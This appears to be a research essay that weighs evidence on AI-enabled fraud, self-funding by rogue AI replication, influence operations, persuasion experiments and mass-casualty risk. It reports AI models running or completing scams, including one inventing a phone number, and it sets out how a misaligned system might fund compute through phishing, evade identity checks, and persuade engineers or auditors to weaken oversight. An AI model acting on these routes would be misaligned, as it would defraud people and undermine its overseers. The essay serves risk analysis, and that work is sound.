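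Developers can weaken a model's safety training without meaning to. Ordinary fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, and developers often fine-tune models for new kinds of work. They can repair some of the damage by adding a small number of safe examples to the training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of safe behaviour into a set of 100 harmful ones, the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning was 23 per cent instead of 91.8, still well above the original 1.8 per cent.

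Refusal training teaches a model how to respond to other people's requests. Arditi and colleagues used harmful instructions to find a direction in models' activations that controls refusal, so their results don't show whether that direction would become active when an agent came up with a harmful step in its own plan. A deceptively aligned system would also have good reason to refuse criminals, since helping them would attract its developer's attention, and its refusals would look the same as those of a model with no hidden goal.

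## Does AI-enabled fraud show that an AI could fund itself?

A misaligned system that stays on its developer's computers has no bills to pay. Money starts to matter if the system gets out, or if somebody leaves a downloaded open-weight model running unsupervised. Either one would need machines to run on, and the companies that rent them out cut off customers who stop paying. With more money, it could run more copies of itself and hire people for work it can't do online.

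METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes a scenario in which AI agents obtain their own weights, earn money, buy or rent computing power, and copy themselves until people can no longer easily shut them all down. METR found no decisive barrier to this for sufficiently capable agents. It suggested that they could earn money through business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to transfer money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts losses from this fraud at $3 billion in 2025, so a 5 per cent share would be $150 million a year.

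To take that share, a system would have to do every job in a scam: find victims, win their trust, impersonate someone else, receive the money, and hide where it came from.

### What the fraud totals count

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The other participants were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. The employee made 15 transfers, totaling about $25 million, to five bank accounts. AI generated the imitations, but people planned the fraud, and somebody had to control the accounts.

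The FBI first counted AI-related fraud separately in its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which labels 22,364 complaints "AI Related". The label is an extra description, so each complaint also appears under a crime type such as investment or romance fraud. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, the label covers complaints that mentioned AI, and their losses came to $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) puts losses from all cyber-enabled crime at nearly $21 billion, so the AI-related share is about 4 per cent.

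That share could be too low or too high. Victims who don't realise a voice or profile was fake won't mention AI, and the FBI says the count may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. But victims of a bogus "AI trading" company might mention AI even if the criminals never used it. This second error could be large, because investment scams make up $632 million of the $893 million.

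Even an exact total would not show which tasks the AI did. The uses that KTVU lists from the FBI's report are fake social profiles, cloned voices, identity documents, and videos of public figures or relatives. All are forms of impersonation, and none involves moving money.

### Finding victims and winning their trust

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues measured how well AI could research people and write to them. Phishing means sending messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and spear phishing tailors the message to one person. The researchers recruited 101 people through universities, told them to expect marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. In the group sent an ordinary phishing email, 12 per cent clicked the link. Emails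 written by human experts got 54 per cent to click, as did emails from an AI tool that searched the web for each person and wrote a personal message. When a person also checked the AI's work, the figure was 56 per cent.

With about 25 people in each group, the study is too small to rank the three better methods, but it does show a large difference in cost. Researching and writing to one target by hand took about 34 minutes, while the AI did it for roughly four cents.

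Later results were less dramatic. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people clicked, which is 11 per cent of the volunteers and 4.5 per cent of the emails. The emails used templates without research on each person, and receiving several within a few days may have made the volunteers more careful. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated AI-written emails as realistic and less suspicious than real phishing samples. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people whether they would open the link in hypothetical workplace messages. Ratings and stated intentions are weaker evidence than clicks, and clicks don't show that people would have paid.

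In romance-baiting, a scammer spends weeks building an intimate friendship by text, then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficked workers. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff did nothing but find victims and build trust, largely from scripts. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish.

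The same team tested whether AI could build trust on its own. For a week, 22 volunteers each texted with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with software that added typos, delayed its replies and restarted the conversation after long silences. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 10 volunteers (46 per cent) and the human persuaded four (18 per cent). The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI.

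The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, not experienced scammers, and the human and AI partners recommended different apps for different reasons. The trial is therefore good evidence that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week, but not that it outperforms a professional scammer.

Criminals already use AI for fraud on a large scale. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio, GTG-15001, that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude secretly played most of the people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 users and produced about 2.36 million messages. Users bought coins in the app to keep talking, and the studio tracked which of them had begun to suspect a bot. In a few conversations, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed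 in character. Anthropic gives no figure for the studio's income.

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested whether models would carry out a scam without a jailbreak. Ten current models played a seller who offers free patio furniture and wants a $70 delivery fee in advance. The instructions never used the word "scam". The same model played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from trusting to wary. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, and running both sides cost about 2.5 cents for each payment obtained. Grok refused every time. Claude Opus usually agreed to take payment only on delivery, which made the scam fail.

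Only the wariest buyers, who wanted signs that the seller was a real person who could be found, often refused to pay. They paid in 21 per cent of the conversations in which the seller went along with the task. The Kimi model gave these buyers a made-up phone number 16 times, and they paid all 16 times. Its instructions contained no name or number, so it invented the number without being asked. That is slight evidence about the model's propensity to lie as well as its skill, though it lied in pursuit of a goal that a person had set. Sellers also took the money in 133 conversations after identifying the exchange as a possible scam, which is another sign of weak restraint.

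These buyers were AI models told that they were in a simulation and wanted the furniture, so their payment rate can't be applied to the public. The low cost of the conversations is a more reliable finding. The compound insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI, which seems to conflict with this finding, but a romance scam takes weeks of messages, while Squire's typical successful sale took three turns.

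### Receiving the money and hiding it

Squire gave the sellers in her test their payment details in their instructions. She did not test whether they could open marketplace or payment accounts, which is much harder for a system with no legal identity. Banks, exchanges and payment companies usually have to check who their customers are, often by asking for documents and a live picture of their face.

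Scam compounds reserve the later stages of a scam for people. Once a victim trusts the scammer, a junior worker has to hand the conversation to senior staff, who extract the money and manage the fake investment site and the laundering. Insiders said this work was too important to risk on automation. The compounds are being cautious with large sums that take weeks of work to obtain, which doesn't prove that an AI would fail at these stages.

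Criminals have found ways to get past identity checks with little human effort. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal whose bots opened accounts automatically, also set up copies of companies' verification pages. Victims who visited these pages completed a genuine identity check with their own documents, while the criminal's software intercepted the connection and captured the approved session. An AI system could use the same method without a face or passport of its own. Live contact is harder to fake for long. GTG-15001 hired gig workers for its video calls, although Gressel and colleagues found that scammers in the compounds routinely used AI face-swapping in brief calls.

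Stolen money then has to pass through accounts that don't lead back to the thief. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) notes that it commonly goes through mule accounts, whose owners often don't know they are helping criminals. Scammers recruit these people with job offers or romance scams, so recruitment depends on winning trust, which AI does well. Keeping a mule is harder, because the mule can stop answering or take the money, and a bank can freeze the account. A program also can't threaten a mule in person, as a gang can.

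Cryptocurrency would let an AI avoid banks, since anyone can create a digital wallet without showing identification. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security risks, describes AI agents that control their own wallets and make payments without continuous human oversight. Victims are also used to paying this way. The FBI marked 181,565 complaints in 2025 as involving cryptocurrency. A system could spend the proceeds at hosting companies that accept cryptocurrency and ask customers few questions. But it would have fewer suppliers to choose from and could not collect from victims who can only pay by card or bank transfer.

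### The trade in stolen AI access

A system could also steal what it would otherwise buy. According to Help Net Security, Google regards the cost of the best models and powerful computers as one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. A criminal market has developed to help attackers avoid this cost.

Thieves search public code, mobile apps and websites for AI keys that customers exposed by accident, or trick a company's AI software into revealing them. They sell the keys to brokers, who supply resellers of discounted AI access, and the resellers switch keys as each one runs out. One group, GTG-50021, sold what it advertised as cheap access to Claude, but customers got a different model, along with software that stole their Claude logins for sale to other resellers. Anthropic notes that a thief can sell a stolen key, run attacks at the owner's expense, and make the activity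 look like the owner's. One attacker used a single stolen key for about three weeks. Google found a server that managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI and cloud services.

An AI without an owner would gain little from using a stolen AI key, because the developer can cancel the key. A stolen cloud key could give it a machine to run on, if the victim's account had access to suitable hardware. It would lose that machine once the victim noticed the bill, so it would have to spread copies of itself over several accounts. It could also sell spare keys, because the brokers have little reason to care who is selling.

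Determined users can get past an AI company's sign-up checks on a large scale. Anthropic says that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, to copy Claude's abilities into its own models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba moved to a second pool. But Alibaba had staff and money, which an AI system starting from nothing would lack.

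### Tests of whether an AI can support itself

RepliBench (2025), a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures the skills that a self-copying system would need: getting resources, stealing its own weights, installing itself on new machines and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine when only the hardest versions were used. Models could rent cloud machines and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that ran reliably. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) later put success on its self-replication tests at 60 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023.

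RepliBench's ten tries are too generous as a guide to survival, because a failed identity check may get an account blocked for good.

An AI that earned money legally would not have to hide from the police. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude sold goods below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Newer models with better tools did better in a second trial. The test was easy in one respect, since Anthropic supplied the premises and the starting money. Both RepliBench and the first shop trial used models from early 2025, so those models' failures are weak evidence about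 agents in late 2026.

### A month's budget

This example combines measured figures with assumptions, and its purpose is to show which numbers matter. Assume the system needs a server with eight advanced AI chips, that each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, and that a month has 720 hours:

8 × $2.50 × 720 = $14,400 a month.

Suppose it pays for this with phishing emails. Its income per email is

(chance of a click) × (chance that a click leads to payment) × (size of payment) − (cost of sending).

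Heiding and colleagues use an industry estimate of $136 per payment. Sending an email costs about one cent, because spam filters block a web address after roughly 100 emails and a new address costs about a dollar. Nobody has a reliable figure for what share of clicks lead to payment, so they borrowed rates of 0.6, 2.35 and 7.9 per cent from legitimate online marketing. The table shows how many emails a month would cover the rent, using the click rates from the two studies.

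| Clicks that lead to payment | Emails needed if 54% click | Emails needed if 4.5% click |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 33,400 | 539,000 |
| 2.35% | 8,400 | 108,000 |
| 7.9% | 2,500 | 30,000 |

The answers differ by a factor of more than 200, mostly because of numbers that nobody has measured in real fraud. The middle row requires 8,400 personal emails a month, or under 300 a day, which is little work for a machine. In the worst case, writing the emails alone would cost over $21,000 at the AI tool's 2024 price of four cents each. One server might not handle that volume, and the system would also need about 5,400 new web addresses every month.

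Similarly, the marketplace scam would need 206 payments of $70, or about seven a day, to cover the month's costs. The conversations would cost almost nothing, so success would mainly depend on finding real buyers and keeping the payment accounts open. Hacking is also cheap, at an estimated $50 in AI costs for each break-in in the Cairn shop campaign, but no one has shown that the campaign made money.

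The budget leaves out several costs. If the people who launder the money keep half of it, the system would have to send about 17,000 emails instead of 8,400. The first month's rent is due before the first scam pays, so the system would also need a stolen account or somebody's money to start. A smaller model on one chip would need only $1,800 a month, but it would probably be worse at fraud.

### What still stands in the way

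Talking convincingly to victims is no longer much of an obstacle to an AI funding itself through fraud, and identity checks are becoming less of one. The strongest obstacle is keeping accounts and money mules available over time. Victims complain, and each complaint can lead a bank, marketplace or hosting company to close an account. A criminal whose accounts all close in the same week loses a week's income, but an AI that relied on fraud to pay for its computing would lose the machines it runs on, unless it had savings or copies elsewhere.

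The evidence therefore makes it plausible that a capable agent could pay for one server for a few months, especially if it started with stolen access. It gives much less support to METR's larger scenario. Moving $150 million a year would take many more money mules and accounts, attract far more attention from banks and the police, and require sellers willing to supply that much computing power to a customer with no identity.

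One willing person would remove many of these difficulties. Someone with a passport could open the accounts, pass the video checks and sign the rental contract without knowing who the employer is. The gig workers on GTG-15001's dating apps joined by invitation and were paid to tap on replies that a model had written.

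## Does the small reach of AI influence operations mean AI persuades poorly?

An AI system that needed a person to open accounts for it would have to persuade someone to do it. The evidence on how well it could do that seems contradictory. AI companies keep exposing covert propaganda campaigns that used their models, and most reached almost nobody. Yet in experiments, AI systems have changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did.

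### How investigators measure reach

An influence operation is a covert attempt to sway public debate. Its effect is hard to measure by polling the audience before and after, because investigators rarely find an operation before it starts, and opinions about a war or an election have many other causes. View counts are easy to get but can mislead. News outlets reported that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen posts from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, objected that this figure left out other platforms and did not show how often each person had seen the posts.

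Nimmo, then head of investigations at the social media analysis company Graphika, proposed tracking how far a message travels, because an operation can't change a community's beliefs until its message reaches that community. His scale has six levels:

- Category One: the message stays in one community on one platform. In 2017 a Polish campaign produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and was over within a couple of hours.
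- Category Two: it spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading.
- Category Three: it appears on several platforms and spreads to new communities there.
- Category Four: mainstream media carry it. The *Los Angeles Times* once embedded two of the Russian agency's tweets in a news story.
- Category Five: a celebrity or politician repeats it.
- Category Six: it leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or it calls for violence. Russian military intelligence reached this level in 2016, when leaks of stolen Democratic Party emails led senior party officials to resign.

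Nimmo grades an operation by its potential at one moment. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and told one side to feel free to bring guns. Nimmo places this incident in Category Six, although fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt.

### What the exposed operations achieved

Anthropic describes nine influence operations in its 2026 misuse report. One of the largest belonged to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that apparently worked for paying clients. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, using Claude to write new stories and to slant real ones. More than 250 fake accounts on X added comments. Anthropic found little sign that real people responded.

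OpenAI's reports describe similar failures. A cluster of accounts OpenAI calls "Tech and Tariffs" never spread beyond a single platform. Another campaign promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank that listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), 34 of the 36 articles that investigators sampled from its website were copies of other people's work. ChatGPT wrote social media posts advertising the site, but few people saw them.

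The table lists the operations in order of grade.

| Operation | What it ran | Known response | Category | Exposed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan pro-government posts | Batches of 50 tweets | Reached no real people | One | Anthropic |
| Tech and Tariffs | Posts on one platform | No spread | One | OpenAI |
| LKM Company | 70 sites, over 300 X accounts | Little engagement | Two | Anthropic |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site | No spread; operators claimed millions of views | Two | Anthropic |
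| Iranian opposition group | Impersonation, Instagram networks, its own broadcasters | Unknown | Two | Anthropic |
| Bangladeshi fake news | 300 invented stories, 1,500 headlines, livestreams | None found beyond the channels that posted it | Three | Anthropic |
| Iranian state bodies | Paid promotion on over 100 channels | Sympathetic channels shared it | Three | Anthropic |
| United Arab Emirates officials | About 300 fake accounts, a fake charity | Unconfirmed | Three | Anthropic |
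| International Burke Institute | Website, social media, Telegram channels | Low views; 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers on most Telegram channels | Low Three | OpenAI |
| "Trolling Stone", Argentina | Fake news pages and comments | Single-digit reactions; regional news sites ran some articles | Low Four | OpenAI |
| Radio station, Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts | Audience size not given | Four | Anthropic |
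| Russian state media desks | Articles, captions and scripts | One matching post had about 2,000 views; one confirmed broadcast | Not graded | Anthropic |

The operations that reached mainstream media mostly did so through outlets that someone else had built. Radio Lengo Songo, which carried the Central African material, had belonged to the same Russian network for years. The project All Eyes On Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. In the state media cases, staff and contractors used Claude to sub-edit copy for outlets such as Sputnik and RT, which already had audiences.

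The operation "Trolling Stone" defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, but regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles. The same report describes an account, probably in Russia, whose articles appeared on African news sites, many of them under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline and no credible evidence that he exists. Among newcomers, these two operations came closest to a breakthrough. Both needed a few editors to accept their articles, though OpenAI doesn't know why the Argentine sites did so, and somebody may have paid them.

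Some of the grades are probably too high. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three, although it found no evidence that the videos reached anyone outside the channels that posted them, which would make it Category Two by Nimmo's definition. Even so, the most successful operations now do slightly better than earlier ones did. According to The Decoder, no campaign in an early OpenAI report rose above Category Two.

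Google reported similar evidence. In May 2026 its Threat Intelligence Group said that influence operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were using AI, but that it had not seen the material they made with Gemini appear in public. It judged that none of these attempts had given a campaign a breakthrough capability.

Some operations failed because AI companies stopped them. Anthropic banned LKM Company's account before the network could build a real audience, so its low readership is weak evidence about how convincing its articles were. Anthropic also relies on outside research to learn what happens to the text after Claude writes it.

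### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models between December 2024 and May 2025. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. The models raised average agreement by 9.4 points under typical conditions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

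A conversation with the models shifted people's views by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message from the same models. The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, and each extra claim added about 0.3 points. Instructing the models to argue with information also made some of them less accurate. Under that instruction, 62 per cent of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

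Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that findings on this conflict, since a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 competed with skilled human persuaders, who could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a person. The table shows how much opinions shifted on ten British policy questions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

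| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

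The AI's lead came from its speed, which let it make many more claims. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years each tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

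These effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so most of the loss seems to happen in the first month.

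The comparison favoured the AI in some ways, because people could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, and canvassers usually talk to people in person. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a pound is not much to give away. The researchers told every model to persuade, so the results are evidence only of capability.

### Content, distribution and trust

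The two kinds of evidence are compatible because they measure different parts of persuasion. A propagandist has to produce something convincing, get it in front of people, and give them a reason to believe the source. In the experiments, the researchers solved the second problem by paying people to take part, whereas an influence operation has to attract its own audience. Participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but the conversations in the 2025 study lasted seven exchanges on average, so people were willing to argue with a machine once they had started.

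A small calculation shows how much this matters. The numbers of people are invented, and the shifts come from the 2026 experiments.

average shift in the audience = share who have a conversation × shift per conversation

Suppose 100,000 people see a campaign's posts and 100 of them stop to talk. If an AI moves each of these 100 by 12.9 points, the average shift across the audience is 0.013 points. With human persuaders, who move each person by 7.3 points, it would be 0.007. Both shifts are too small to detect, and the operator would gain far more from finding ten times as many people to talk to than from a better persuader. Most of the exposed operations published articles and short comments rather than attempting conversations. These formats are less persuasive, and hardly anyone read the posts.

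AI has changed content production more than any other part of influence operations. One user in Bangladesh could fill several livestream channels with invented news, and LKM Company could write for readers on six continents. But producing content was rarely the main difficulty. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) observed that operators repeatedly built AI into workflows they already had.

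Distribution has changed less. Models wrote code that logged in to fake accounts, scheduled their posts and made the accounts look established. The Malaysian platform let its users choose how many artificial views a politician should get, but none of this supplied real readers. According to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026), operators in China's large operation also used thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts, which can silence a critic without persuading anyone.

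More worryingly, AI makes it easier for influence operations to exploit the trust people place in others. Google suspects that Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, used AI to clone the voices of real journalists. The UAE operation copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation to publish reports on human rights. In *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, an interview published by Georgetown McCourt School, the propaganda researchers Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein expect generative AI to allow fake personas that respond to people.

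People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then told it that it was him. Claude held live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise that an AI was involved. The operators did not have to find readers or earn their trust, the two hardest parts, because the contacts already read the activist's messages and trusted him. Anthropic graded the whole operation Category Two and does not say whether the conversations changed anyone's mind. The Breakout Scale can't register persuasion in private conversations, because they don't spread.

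### Whom would an autonomous system need to persuade?

An AI system acting against its developer would probably not need public opinion. It might need an engineer to approve a change, an employee to extend its permissions, or an auditor to accept a false explanation. These people already read its output as part of their jobs. Chatbot users also choose to talk to the AI, and hundreds of millions of people do so each week. In the formula above, the share who have a conversation rises from one in a thousand to nearly everyone. Poor reach on social media is therefore almost no evidence that a misaligned system would fail to persuade the people around it.

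Some exposed operations already targeted small numbers of people. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage one influencer to keep criticising the United States. The UAE operation profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic says in its summary that someone delivered such testimony in a live session, but in its account of the case it says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its audience. An AI agent has also pressured a software maintainer without a propagandist directing it.

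The experiments are better evidence than the influence operations of whether an AI could persuade an engineer to break a security rule, but they don't match that situation closely. An engineer knows that the system is an AI, although labeling messages as AI-written has not been found to make them less persuasive. Engineers also know their subject, and in the 2026 experiments the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The largest difference is in how much the person risks by doing what the system asks. Someone who shifts 13 points on a policy question or gives away 21 pence risks little, while an employee who breaks a security rule could lose their career.

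Participants were almost unable to notice when their partner made false claims, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. This would be a problem for an auditor too. An auditor has time and records that the participants lacked, but a system could still overwhelm them with plausible detail. The AI lost its lead when it was limited to human speed and length, so a company could limit how much a system may write to the people who judge it, though the system would still argue about as well as a coached debater.

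Fading persuasion matters less for an AI system inside an organization than for a political campaign. A campaign needs its supporters to hold their opinion until election day, but a system seeking one approval needs a person to agree only for a minute. Lasting help would be harder to secure. An office assistant would have many chances to repeat itself, but whether repeated conversations would keep an opinion in place is still untested.

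A system with thousands of users might try them one after another until somebody helped, but refusals could be dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person it approaches has a 0.5 per cent chance of helping, a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, and otherwise ignores the request. The chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is

0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3,

and a larger pool of users does not improve it. The system would do better if it could pick out the right people. If those it chose were 5 per cent likely to help, the chance would rise to 5/6. Choosing well means predicting what a particular person will do, and METR found that agents in early 2026 were weak at predicting opponents.

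The reports on influence operations, like those on cyberattacks, cover only what the companies caught. A huge AI-run success would be hard to keep secret for long, because journalists, platforms and researchers would have many chances to notice a campaign that reached millions. They would have far fewer chances to notice one aimed at five officials. Anthropic learned of the activist's impersonation because the operators used Claude. The 2025 study suggests that they could have used an open-weight model on their own computers without losing much persuasive power. In the study, a second model picked the most persuasive of several possible replies from a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024.

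## What does the absence of a mass-casualty AI attack show?

An attack that killed thousands would be much harder to miss than a scheme aimed at five officials, so sceptics can reasonably argue from the fact that nobody has traced a mass-casualty attack to AI. Capable models have been public since late 2022, hundreds of millions of people use them, and anyone can strip the refusals from an open-weight model. Some of those people want to kill on a large scale, and if AI gave them much help, one of them should have succeeded by now.

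Even a mass-casualty attack might not always be detected. Anthropic points out that investigators would struggle to tell a deliberate release of one virus from a natural outbreak, because the virus already circulates. Still, an attack big enough to settle the argument would probably be detected.

### Attackers who consulted chatbots

The sceptics' claim that there has been no mass-casualty AI attack is true only on a narrow definition. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, first at home and then at a school. According to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), she had spent months talking to ChatGPT about guns, explosives and mass shootings. It gave her advice on a gun magazine she had made, and once estimated how many people a gunman might kill. OpenAI had closed one of her accounts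 in June 2025 but did not tell the police, although some employees urged it to. The company says it found her second account only after the shooting.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremists online, lists more than 30 public cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, and links them to over 70 deaths, according to the Czech news report *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (Novinky.cz, 2026). One is the explosion near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the group behind it was aligned with Al Qaeda and had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making. Another is the bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The Breaking Defense opinion article *Overlooking the obvious* says law enforcement called it the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to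 build an explosive device.

None of this shows that AI raised the death toll. The Delhi bombers' engineer also used YouTube, according to *Southport Inquiry*, an account of a British public inquiry by the news aggregator HeadTopics. In a Finnish stabbing on the same list, the chatbot's alleged contribution was a map of a school campus. A manager at OpenAI told the inquiry that the number of cases was unsurprising because ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot. As more people use chatbots, more murderers will use them too, whether or not chatbots make them deadlier. The cases do show that some people who want to kill ask chatbots for help and often get answers.

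There is no public case of AI helping someone kill on a large scale with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* found no AI-enabled biological attack, and Breaking Defense still described such attacks as a future danger in September. The sceptical argument still applies to these weapons, and from here on "mass-casualty attack" means a large-scale killing with one of them.

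### How much do three quiet years count?

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose the world should expect 0.02 mass-casualty attacks a year if AI gives attackers no strong help, or one in 50 years. With strong help it should expect 0.1 a year, or one in ten years. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of a quiet period is

P(no attack) = e^(−rate × years).

If mass-casualty attacks occur at a rate of 0.02 per year without strong AI help and 0.1 per year with it, the probability of three years without an attack is e^(−0.06) ≈ 0.94 without strong help and e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74 with it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.74 / 0.94 ≈ 0.79. Someone who initially thought it 50 per cent likely that AI gives strong help should lower that probability to 44 per cent, so the absence of an attack is only weak evidence for the sceptics' view. At these rates, it would take more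 than 27 years without an attack to lower the probability to 10 per cent.

The absence of attacks is much stronger evidence against the bolder claim that strong help means an average of one attack a year. Three years without an attack would lower a 50 per cent belief in that claim to about 5 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence that chatbots have not made such attacks an annual event, but poor evidence about whether they have made a small risk five times larger.

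Strong AI help may have existed for less than three years. Anthropic says its tests clearly placed its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer say this of its current models. If strong help has existed for only one year, the likelihood ratio is 0.92 and the belief falls to just 48 per cent. An attack also takes time to prepare, so anyone who got useful help this year might not have acted on it yet.

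The true rates may also be lower than the invented ones. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimated the yearly chance that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. His baseline was 0.15 per cent. He thought it might rise to 1 per cent if future AI systems enabled a further 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped to plan the attack. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) gave somewhat lower median estimates, of 0.1 per cent for the baseline and 0.6 per cent with such AI systems.

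These estimates are very uncertain, and Righetti's range for the higher figure is 0.15 to 13 per cent. With his central figures, three years without an attack have a likelihood ratio of 0.97, which would lower a 50 per cent belief only to 49 per cent. Yet he puts expected deaths at about 2,000 a year before the change and 14,000 after it, because one successful attack could kill millions. Such a risk causes no deaths in almost every year, so a few years without an attack can't show that it is small.

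### Five explanations for the quiet

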